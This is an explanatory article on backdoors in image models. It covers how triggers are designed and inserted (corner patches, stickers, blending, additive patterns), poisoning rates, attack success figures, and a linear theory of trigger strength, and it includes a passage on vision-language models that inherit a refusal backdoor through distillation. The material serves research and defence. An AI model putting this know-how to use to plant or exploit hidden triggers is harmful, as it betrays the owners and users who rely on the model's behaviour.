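# Physical triggers for image backdoors: fixed simple patches and optimised ones

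## What an image backdoor is and what makes a trigger physical

An image backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a computer-vision model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a particular visual cue, the trigger, appears in a picture, the model gives an output the attacker chose in advance. The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier that reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

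*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first work on the subject, starts from the fact that many users download a finished neural network or pay someone else to train one. Training means adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the correct labels on a large set of examples, which takes a lot of computing. A careful user will check the finished model on pictures held back for testing, but a backdoored model passes because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

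To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the picture, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer changes the classification if the trigger is found. An attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user specifies the architecture, so the attacker needs weights that make a single network do both jobs. In practice, training on tampered examples produces such weights.

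### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors and adversarial examples differ in what the attacker can change, though they are easy to confuse because either can take the form of a sticker on a stop sign. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$. An adversarial example is an input altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker has to accept $\theta$ as fixed and search for an alteration that fools the model. To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses the alteration first and relies on training to produce a $\theta$ that responds to it.

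This gives the backdoor attacker a lot of freedom. Gu and colleagues compare their sticker with those of an earlier group, who had to design patterns that would fool a network with no backdoor. A backdoor attacker can "freely choose" the trigger, and so can pick one that people are less likely to notice. *PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning, also notes that a block of plain colour is enough for a backdoor trigger, while simple patterns achieve little as adversarial perturbations. Those need a method such as gradient-based search, which follows the slope of the model's error to find damaging pixel changes.

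A backdoor attacker needs more access than an adversarial attacker, who does not need to interfere with training. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

Gu and colleagues doubted that a cure for adversarial examples would also cure backdoors. They thought of adversarial inputs as bugs in a model that nobody had tampered with, whereas a backdoor relies on neural networks' intended ability to recognise some property of an input and treat it specially. *Backdoor Learning*, a 2020 survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues, supports this doubt by citing later experiments which suggest that adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples, may increase the risk from backdoors.

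Still, a backdoor trigger and an adversarial example can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year programme on detecting backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. When a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example. The programme's testers therefore tried to make their models robust to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major issue. The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise when a model learns a shortcut from clean data, such as always associating cows with grass. Whether a weakness is a backdoor depends on whether somebody planted it, which the model's behaviour alone doesn't show.

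### What a trigger consists of

A patch trigger covers or replaces a small region of the picture. It is defined by a mask, which determines the pixels it covers and therefore its size and location, and a pattern, which gives those pixels the values that make up its colour and texture.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact definition, based on the smallest box that encloses the whole trigger. The trigger's location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel, and its appearance is the colour and arrangement of the trigger's pixels inside the box. This definition makes size part of appearance. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and Xu, 2023) varies size separately from position and colour, which is more convenient for experiments. A trigger is static if its location and appearance are the same in every training and test image.

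Hand-placed triggers are still in use. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a trigger for models that answer questions about images. The trigger is a square of 56 by 56 pixels in the bottom-right corner, six pixels from each edge. Its location is fixed but its colours and texture adapt to the picture, so it is only partly static. It covers a sixteenth of a picture that measures 224 pixels on each side, but only about a third of one percent of a picture that measures 1,024. The model's software then resizes the image, including the trigger.

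An attacker can also make the backdoor depend on a particular property of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe models that react to a coloured polygon only when it is in a specific place, such as the bottom left of the main object, and others that react only if the polygon is red. For triggers meant to affect a single class, the testers also put the polygon on pictures of other classes and left those labels correct, because the model might otherwise have learned only to recognise the polygon.

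### Measuring an attack

Backdoor experiments report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen result, which in classification is a class called the target label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attack needs both to be high, because a user who sees poor clean accuracy will reject the model.

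An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues trained face-recognition models on photographs of ten volunteers. Their models without a backdoor had an "attack success rate" of about 10 percent, as expected with ten possible answers.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. With $n$ clean examples and $m$ triggered ones, it is $m/(n+m)$. The rate an attacker needs varies widely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned pictures to a face dataset of roughly 600,000, about one in 12,000, and reached an attack success rate above 90 percent. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied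 a newer type of image model and found that some of their models reached an attack success rate of only 40 to 70 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The two studies used different datasets, models and triggers, so the poisoning rate needed in one does not reliably predict the rate needed in another.

Poisoned examples also differ in their labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and changes its label to the target. For example, a stop sign with a sticker goes into the training set as "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the picture and its label can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the label stays correct. To teach the model to link the trigger to "speed limit", the attacker adds it to pictures of speed limit signs.

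NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic, because the attacker may not control the labelling, but adds that they typically need more poisoned examples. This is because a picture of a speed-limit sign already contains everything the model needs to label it correctly, so the model can learn the label without relying on the sticker. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one remedy, in which the attacker first distorts the poisoned pictures to weaken their natural features, so that the trigger is easier to learn than they are.

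### The training loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels. When the training set contains triggered examples, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean picture with correct label $y_i$, $x'_j$ is a picture with the trigger in it, $y_t$ is the target label, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The first sum keeps clean accuracy high, and the second trains the model to predict $y_t$ when the trigger is present.

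With $\lambda=1$, this is the objective in Wenger and colleagues' paper, and ordinary training on a poisoned dataset minimises it. The victim runs that training without knowing that the second sum is there. An attacker who can only add data cannot set $\lambda$, but can get a similar effect by adding more triggered pictures. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that, if we average each part instead of summing it, the weight on the triggered part in a BadNets attack equals the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, that weight is one ninth.

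### Two kinds of attacker

What triggers an attacker can use depends on how much of this process the attacker controls.

The weaker attacker can only add data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and slips in a few examples, perhaps as an insider on a data-collection team. Such an attacker can use any trigger chosen in advance, such as a white square or a pair of glasses, or can optimise one using a surrogate model. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024), the attacker has no access to the victim's data or model, so they train a surrogate with a different architecture on separate data. They then adjust the trigger until the surrogate assigns the target label. A trigger tuned on one model may not work on another.

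The stronger attacker controls training. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, this attacker may add examples, change the learning rate or set weights by hand, so long as the finished model has the right architecture and passes the user's accuracy check. The stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, and can also let the trigger and the model adapt to each other during training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) gives the example of the Wasserstein backdoor, in which a second network produces the triggers. That network learns by comparing clean and triggered pictures inside the victim model's internal representation, which someone who only contributes pictures has no access to.

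### Digital and physical triggers

Planting the backdoor is half the job. The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the finished model.

A digital trigger goes into the image file. Wenger and colleagues observe that using one requires access to the image-processing pipeline while the system is running. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker who can alter images between the camera and the model has already broken into the system. A physical trigger requires only an object in the camera's view, such as a sticker on a sign or a scarf around the attacker's neck.

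*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) clearly describes what makes a trigger physical in audio. The attacker can't edit the recording and can only play a sound in the room, which the microphone picks up along with everything else. The attacker also can't choose when the sound occurs in the recording. The study excludes noises loud enough to drown out the speaker, because they would also defeat a model without a backdoor. The same limits apply to images. The attacker can put an object in the scene but can't choose which pixels it will cover, and fooling a model by hiding a whole stop sign isn't evidence of a backdoor.

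A trigger is physically realisable if someone can make it as a real object or mark and it still works after a camera has photographed it. Anyone with tape can make a white square, but the 56-pixel trigger described above is hard to make physically because its colours and texture depend on the picture underneath, and a printed sticker's pattern is fixed.

The second half is harder because a camera changes the trigger's apparent size, position and colour, and a model trained only on a static trigger may not respond to the altered version. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, concludes that physical objects can be highly effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. One response is to vary the trigger during training. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on models that locate objects in a scene, randomly chooses the trigger's view,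 scale and position for each poisoned picture.

### By hand or by optimisation

An attacker must decide whether a simple trigger chosen by hand is enough or whether to optimise its location and pixel values together.

An attacker can make a simple trigger without a model to optimise against, and anyone can reproduce it. But Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) judge in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that attacks with ready-made triggers may be less effective and easier to detect, and that optimisation can improve both properties but takes more computation. Optimisation also makes the trigger depend on a particular model, which was already a difficulty with adversarial examples. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that optimised triggers usually generalise poorly because they overfit to one model structure or to one stage of its training. This is a serious problem for an attacker who has only a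 surrogate model.

Researchers use the word "joint" for different things. Here, joint optimisation means choosing a trigger's location and pixel values together by minimising one objective. The victim's weights need not be part of the search. Trigger-model co-training means learning the trigger and the model's weights together, and in general requires control of training. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a clear case of co-training. A generator network turns random noise into triggers, and in each round of training the attacker updates the model on both parts of the loss and the generator on the triggered part. The paper calls this training the two "jointly", although it also describes a simplified version for an attacker who can only poison data. Wenger and colleagues use "joint loss optimization" to refer only to the two-part loss above. Their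 trigger is an everyday object, and they don't optimise any part of it.

*TrojanZoo* (2020) compares a trigger fixed in advance, a trigger optimised before training, and a trigger learned along with the model (co-training). When the trigger was nearly transparent, co-training raised the attack success rate by over 60 percent compared with the fixed trigger. An attacker who can only add data can't count on this gain. The result is also weak evidence about the kind of trigger that someone would stick on a sign, such as a piece of white tape, because the tape is opaque.

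## The corner square and the stop-sign sticker: how a trigger is put into an image

A trigger can be as small as one bright pixel. Gu and colleagues used a trigger this small in the first of their BadNets experiments, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They later used stickers on road signs, first in image files and then on a real stop sign near their office.

### One bright pixel

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and two fully connected layers, which use the filters' output to choose one of the ten digits. When trained without a backdoor, it classified 99.5 percent of images correctly.

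Gu and colleagues tried a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels as triggers, both in the bottom-right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in clean pictures, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident. They then picked training pictures at random and added a copy of each, with the trigger on it and a wrong label. The originals stayed in the training set with their correct labels, so the same digit appeared under two labels and the trigger was the only difference between the two pictures.

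In one version of the attack, triggered pictures of one digit took the label of another. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of original and target digit with the single-pixel trigger. In the worst case, where triggered 1s were meant to be labelled as 5s, the network missed the attacker's label on 0.09 percent of test pictures. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Gu and colleagues report an error on clean pictures of between 0.45 and 0.67 percent, against 0.5 percent for the network without a backdoor, a difference too small to make a user reject the model.

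In a second version, every triggered digit took the label of the next digit up, so a triggered 3 became a 4. The network therefore had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, and a simple rule such as "bright corner means 4" would not work. Even so, it failed to give the new label on only 0.56 percent of triggered pictures on average, and its error on clean pictures was slightly lower than that of the honestly trained network.

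Gu and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 10, 33 and 50 percent. A rate of 50 percent means adding a triggered copy of every picture in the training set. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but slightly raised the error on clean pictures, and 10 percent was enough. That is far more than the one picture in 12,000 that Chen and colleagues needed for faces, but the BadNets attacker runs the training and has little reason to use less. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who only contributes data can't do.

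They then looked at the filters in the network's first layer and found some that seemed to do nothing except detect the trigger.

### Stickers on road signs

The second experiment used a detector that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its dataset held 8,612 images, each with a box marking the sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign.

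Gu and colleagues used the bounding boxes to locate the sign in each picture and scale the sticker to it. They had no record of the sign's angle, so they couldn't tilt the sticker to match. The sticker stayed in the same place on the sign, but its position and size in the image varied. By the strict definition this isn't a static trigger, and it is a better test of how a real sticker would work than a pixel in the corner of the image.

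In the main attack, stop signs with the sticker were labelled "speed limit". Gu and colleagues don't report what share of the sign images they poisoned. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
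| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |

Gu and colleagues say the backdoored networks would pass a user's checks because their average clean accuracy is comparable to the honest network's. But the last row shows that with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, which a user who checks each class separately might well notice.

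A second attack gave signs with the yellow square a random wrong label, and accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3 percent. A network without the backdoor was 82.0 percent accurate on the same signs and 90.0 percent accurate on clean ones. So the yellow square lowers accuracy by about eight points even without a backdoor, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop.

Finally, Gu and colleagues stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This result is important because the network had learned the trigger from squares pasted into image files, yet it still responded to a real piece of paper. But a single photograph can't give a success rate or show how far the note could shift before the backdoor stopped working. Later experiments found that sensitivity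 to such shifts is a serious weakness of fixed triggers.

### What survives retraining

Many users adapt a downloaded network to their own task by keeping the layers that extract visual features and retraining the rest, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues asked whether a backdoor would survive this.

BadNets considers a user who downloads the backdoored American sign detector and adapts it to Swedish signs. The Swedish dataset has five categories instead of three, so the user enlarges the last layer and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch, using only clean Swedish pictures. The convolutional layers stay unchanged.

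The resulting network classified 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 percent for a network adapted from an American one without a backdoor. Adding the trigger to the signs lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6 percent, and the other network's by 2.5 points, to 70.2 percent.

The 25 percent drop reported in the paper's abstract fits a strengthened version of the attack, not the plain one. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fire only when the trigger is present. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor $k$ before the user downloaded the network. At $k=20$, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 45.1 percent, about 25 points below the honest network's, and clean accuracy was 68.3 percent. At $k=100$, the two figures were 30.8 and 59.4 percent, and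 the loss of clean accuracy would be easy to notice.

These neurons probably explain why the backdoor survives. They sit in the layers that the user keeps, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that they also fire on Swedish signs with the trigger. The user's clean pictures never contain the trigger, so the neurons stay inactive during retraining, and training can't adjust the weights that lead out of an inactive neuron. When a sticker appears, the neurons send a strong signal into new layers that weren't trained to handle it. Because the final layers are new, the attacker can't easily choose which wrong label comes out, and Gu and colleagues count any large drop in accuracy as a success.

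Gu and colleagues also looked at how a backdoored network might reach its users. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained networks, listed 39 models. They found 22 linked pages without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is the original. One model's checksum didn't match the downloadable file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

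### Replacement, blending and addition

Gu and colleagues put all their digital triggers into the picture in the same way: the trigger's pixels took the place of the picture's. In symbols, this is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $x$ is the clean picture, $m$ is the mask, $p$ is the pattern and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the new picture takes the pattern's value. Where it is 0, the picture stays as it was.

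*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on detecting backdoors, uses this formula to describe patch triggers in general. Its mask has one value for each pixel, anywhere from 0 to 1, which applies to red, green and blue alike. This continuous range helps when searching for a trigger by optimisation, because small changes in the mask produce small changes in the loss.

A mask value between 0 and 1 gives blending, in which the picture shows through the trigger. Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 with the formula

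$$x' = \alpha\, k + (1-\alpha)\, x$$

where $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. This is the same formula as before with a mask of $\alpha$ at every pixel. Their patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise, and each covered the whole picture.

Chen and colleagues saw that the attacker can use a different $\alpha$ in training and at test time. A small value in training makes the trigger hard for a person to spot in the dataset, and a large value at test time makes the backdoor more likely to work. In one experiment they added 115 pictures with the noise blended in at 0.2. When they tested the finished model, the attack success rate was under 2 percent with the noise at 0.1, 54 percent at 0.2, and 97 percent at 0.5.

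Training with faint triggers makes the attack less effective. Chen and colleagues also pasted images of glasses onto photographs of faces, using a mask that left the rest of the face unchanged. With opaque, black-framed glasses of medium size, 57 poisoned pictures gave an attack success rate of around 90 percent. When they blended the same glasses in at a ratio of 0.2 for training, 115 pictures gave only 22 percent, even though they tested with fully opaque glasses.

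The third method is addition. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wanted poisoned pictures that would pass human inspection, and a black-and-white square stamped on a photograph of a bird looks odd even if the label is right. They kept the square's design but used it only to nudge the pixels underneath:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + a\,s,\; 0,\; 255)$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ where the original pattern is white, $-1$ where it is black and 0 everywhere else, and $a$ is the amplitude. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255, because the image file can't store values outside that range. Turner and colleagues show amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64. At an amplitude of 255, every affected pixel becomes fully black or fully white, so adding the pattern has the same effect as replacing the pixels with it.

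Addition is still in use. *Checkerboard* (2026) computes a checkerboard pattern from a formula instead of finding it by numerical search, adds it to the picture and clips the result. The attacker can also multiply the pattern's amplitude at test time, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues raised $\alpha$.

### Nine pixels, before and after

A 3 by 3 white square in the bottom-right corner of a 32 by 32 greyscale picture changes nine of its 1,024 pixels, or 0.88 percent. The mask is 1 at those nine pixels and 0 at the other 1,015, and the pattern is 255 (white) wherever the mask is 1.

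Suppose the nine pixels start with the values on the left. Replacement gives the values on the right:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 60 & 80 & 100\\ 80 & 120 & 140\\ 100 & 160 & 240\end{bmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{bmatrix} 255 & 255 & 255\\ 255 & 255 & 255\\ 255 & 255 & 255\end{bmatrix}$$

Blending at 0.2 keeps four fifths of each old value and adds a fifth of 255, which is 51. The top-left pixel becomes $0.8\times 60+51=99$. Addition with an amplitude of 32 raises every pixel by 32, except that the bottom-right one would reach 272 and clipping brings it back to 255. The results are

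$$\text{blending: }\begin{bmatrix} 99 & 115 & 131\\ 115 & 147 & 163\\ 131 & 179 & 243\end{bmatrix}\qquad \text{addition: }\begin{bmatrix} 92 & 112 & 132\\ 112 & 152 & 172\\ 132 & 192 & 255\end{bmatrix}$$

Replacement gives the nine pixels the same values in every poisoned picture, so the model gets a consistent signal. After blending or addition, their values still depend on the original picture. Blending changes the darkest pixel by 39 levels and the brightest by only 3, so a white trigger nearly disappears on a bright background. Addition changes all nine pixels by the same amount, except where the result is clipped.

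Replacement also best describes a real sticker, because opaque tape hides whatever is behind it. To blend a pattern into a whole image, an attacker would have to alter everything the camera sees. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible in the real world, especially at test time, so they turned to glasses.

### Why the corner

*Neural Cleanse* tested its defence on models backdoored with a white square in the bottom-right corner of the image, where it would "not cover any important part of the image", such as a face or a sign. The researchers chose a shape and colour that didn't occur naturally in the pictures. The square covered roughly 1 percent of the image, which was 4 by 4 pixels for digits and German road signs, and 24 by 24 for larger photographs of faces. With poisoning rates of 10 to 20 percent, the attack success rate was above 97 percent on all four tasks.

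Leaving the object visible helps with stealth and also makes a wrong answer better evidence of a backdoor, because a square in the corner seldom misleads a clean model, although the yellow square in BadNets did to some extent.

Stamping a trigger in the corner also takes less work than putting stickers on road signs, for which Gu and colleagues needed a bounding box around every sign. A researcher needs only the dimensions of the image and can use the same few pixels for every picture in any dataset.

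A single corner is a poor place for a trigger if the victim's training software randomly flips and crops images to add variety, as is common. A flip moves the square to the other side and a crop may cut it off, so the intended trigger appears less often during training. Turner and colleagues, who point out this problem, put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored to match, so that flips leave the design unchanged and some of it is always visible after a crop.

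The corner of the image is an even less suitable place for a trigger in a physical attack. An attacker who wants a white square to appear in the bottom-right corner of a photograph has to know exactly how the camera will frame the scene, whereas a Post-it note on a stop sign stays on the sign when the camera moves.

### The corner patch in 2026

Researchers still use the corner patch. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against eight kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour pictures. One trigger is a fixed 3 by 3 black-and-white patch that replaces the pixels in the bottom-right corner. Others are a single bright pixel near the centre, random noise blended in at 0.2, and a small patch that is added and then clipped, so the experiment uses all three formulas. Another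 trigger fits none of them because it bends the picture slightly, moving pixels instead of painting over them.

The most elaborate recent version is the 56 by 56 patch in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, the 2026 study of models that answer questions about images. Patches of a fixed colour proved too conspicuous, so this one is built in layers. The base colour is an even mix of a light grey, with value 205, and the average colour of the region the patch will cover. A random texture of 28 by 28 pixels, tiled to fill the square, goes on top. The texture is the same in every picture, but it is weaker in smooth pictures and stronger in busy ones, particularly where the picture already has a lot of detail. The patch's edges are soft in smooth pictures and hard in busy ones.

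The last step is blending:

$$v' = (1-\alpha M)\odot v + \alpha M\odot P$$

with $\alpha=0.7$, where $v$ is the picture, $M$ is the mask and $P$ is the finished patch. Apart from the letters, this is the replacement formula with a mask value of 0.7 in place of 1.

Colour matching makes the patch change the corner's brightness less. Suppose the corner is a uniform grey of 105. The base colour is halfway between 105 and 205, which is 155, and blending gives $0.3\times105+0.7\times155=140$, so the corner becomes 35 levels brighter. A patch of plain 205 blended in at the same strength would make it 70 levels brighter, and a white square would make it 150 levels brighter. The texture is easier to notice. With the study's settings, pixels in the middle of the patch in a smooth picture would typically still differ from the base colour by about 40 levels, so a person who looked at the corner could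 probably see it.

The researchers used this patch to study distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher". They put the patch on 5 percent of the teacher's training images and paired those images with refusals to answer. They then added triggered images to the student's training data, but included no refusals among the example answers. With one pair of models, the student never refused triggered images when they made up 5 percent or less of its data. At 7.5 percent the attack success rate averaged 4 percent, and at 10 percent it was 99 percent. The student acquired the backdoor from a model someone else had trained, as the Swedish sign detector did.

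The same study also tested an attacker who controls only the teacher, not the student's data. Here the researchers replaced the corner patch with the method of Chen and colleagues, blending random noise into the whole image at a ratio of 0.05. In one pair of models, the student refused 73 percent of triggered images despite having seen none in training, but it also refused 5 percent of clean ones.

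## Why a model learns such a simple trigger: a mathematical account

A white square is easy to learn because it rarely occurs in clean pictures and always comes with the same label in poisoned ones. Recognising stop signs in general requires handling different distances, angles and lighting, whereas detecting the trigger only requires checking a few pixels. Relying on those pixels lowers accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, because the model almost never detects the trigger when it is absent.

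Training curves mostly support this intuition. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that the loss fell much faster on triggered training examples than on clean ones in all nine attacks it studied. In six of them, the loss on triggered examples was close to zero after two passes through the training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) links this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that predict the label before more complex ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests that the loss also falls faster because triggered examples all push the weights towards a single class, while clean examples push them towards many.

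A model doesn't always learn the patch first. With BadNets triggers, which are plain patches, *BackdoorBench* found cases where the loss fell more slowly on triggered pictures than on clean ones, although the model still learned the backdoor well.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) doubled the size of patch triggers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and found that models, especially complex ones, learned the backdoor faster. If the model was flexible enough, its loss on clean test pictures hardly changed even when a large share of the training set was poisoned.

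These experiments don't explain how strong a trigger should be, or which pattern works best at a given strength. Both questions have exact answers in a simplified setting.

### A linear model of the attack

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, treat a picture as a list of numbers, or vector, $x$. The two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, are Gaussian clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ respectively. Both clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much clean pictures vary in each direction. A direction is a pattern of changes to the pixels, such as brightening four corner pixels by the same amount.

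The attack is dirty-label poisoning with an added trigger. The attacker takes negative-class images that make up a fraction $\phi$ of the training set, adds $\alpha v$ to each and changes its label to $+1$. The unit vector $v$ sets the trigger's location and pattern, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

The victim then trains a linear classifier with weights $\theta$. The classifier gives each picture $x$ the score $\theta^\top x$ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Training minimises the squared difference between score and label, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.

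The attacker cares about the trigger alignment $h$, the average value of $v^\top\theta$. It measures how much the score rises for each unit of trigger strength, so a trigger of strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ in a test picture raises the score by $\alpha_{\text{test}}h$. For large numbers of pixels and examples, Flynn and colleagues prove that

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

with

$$A=\tau\phi\, g_{vv}\big(1+2\tau(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}\big),\qquad B=1+\tau g_{\mu\mu},\qquad C=\tau\phi\, g_{vv}\big(1+\tau(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}\big).$$

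The quantity $g_{vv}=v^\top(\lambda I+\tau\Sigma)^{-1}v$ measures how easily the model can put weight on the trigger. If $v$ is a principal direction of the clean data (an eigenvector of $\Sigma$) with variance $s^2$, then $g_{vv}=1/(\lambda+\tau s^2)$, which is larger when the variance is lower. Replacing $v$ with $\mu$ in the first expression gives $g_{\mu\mu}$, which measures how easily the model can separate the two clean classes. The factor $\tau$ corrects for limited training data; it is at most 1 and approaches 1 when there are far more training examples than values in each image.

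For a weak trigger, $h$ is roughly $(A/B)\alpha$. $A$ grows with the share of poisoned examples and with $g_{vv}$. $B$ depends only on the clean data, and a larger $B$ lowers the alignment. $C$ determines how soon extra strength starts to reduce the alignment, which peaks where the two terms in the denominator are equal, at $\alpha^2=B/C$.

Alignment rises and then falls as the trigger strength $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha=0$ the poisoned pictures are mislabelled but have no mark in common, so putting weight on $v$ doesn't help the model fit their labels. A moderate trigger lets the model fit them by putting weight on $v$. With a very strong trigger, a small weight is enough, because the trigger's effect on the score is its strength multiplied by that weight. If the attacker doubles an already large $\alpha$, training roughly halves the weight.

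A smaller weight hurts an attacker who can't strengthen the trigger at test time to compensate. Flynn and colleagues consider such an attacker, who can make the trigger in the training files as strong as they like but is limited in how large a sticker they can put on a stop sign.

### A worked example

Take $\tau=g_{\mu\mu}=g_{vv}=1$ and $\phi=0.05$. Then

$$B=1+1=2,\qquad C=0.05\times(1+0.95)=0.0975,\qquad A=0.05\times(1+1.9)=0.145.$$

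The peak is at $\alpha=\sqrt{2/0.0975}\approx4.5$, where $h$ is about 0.16.

Doubling $g_{vv}$ to 2 leaves $B$ at 2 and doubles $A$ and $C$ to 0.29 and 0.195. The peak moves to $\alpha\approx3.2$ and rises to about 0.23. With $\lambda=0.1$, for example, this doubling means choosing a direction in which the variance of clean pictures is 0.4 instead of 0.9.

| Training strength $\alpha$ | $h$ with $g_{vv}=1$ | $h$ with $g_{vv}=2$ |
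|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.132 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.209 |
| 3.2 | 0.155 | 0.232 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

The direction with lower variance is better at every strength. Flynn and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the trigger is almost unrelated to the difference between the classes, and conclude that the best direction is the one in which clean pictures vary least. The advantage is large for weak triggers but nearly gone at $\alpha=20$, because $A/C$, which governs very strong triggers, doesn't depend on $g_{vv}$.

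Alignment isn't yet a success rate. Let $h_\mu$ be the average of $\mu^\top\theta$, which measures how well the weights follow the real difference between the classes. The attack success rate is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h-h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. The attack works on half the test pictures when $\alpha_{\text{test}}h=h_\mu$. With $g_{vv}=1$, this takes a test trigger of strength 6.5 if the attacker trained at $\alpha=1$, 2.9 if they trained at 4.5, and 6.9 if they trained at 20. In the direction with lower variance, training at the peak brings the figure down to 2.0.

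These formulas fit Chen and colleagues' results with blended triggers. When the glasses were faint in the training images, the backdoor was weak, as expected to the left of the peak. Stronger noise at test time raised the success rate, because $h$ is fixed after training and only $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ changes.

### Why a stronger trigger can improve clean accuracy

Flynn and colleagues also derive a formula for $h_\mu$, which increases with $\alpha$. In the first example, $h_\mu$ rises from 0.45 at $\alpha=0$ towards 0.487, the value the model would reach without the poisoned pictures' term in the training loss.

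A poisoned picture with a weak trigger looks like an ordinary negative picture with the wrong label, so it pulls the classifier in the wrong direction. If the trigger is strong, the model can fit the picture through $v$ and barely change its other weights. At $\alpha=20$, the trigger adds about 1.41 to the score of a typical poisoned picture and the rest of the picture subtracts about 0.49, which gives a score of 0.93, close to the label of 1.

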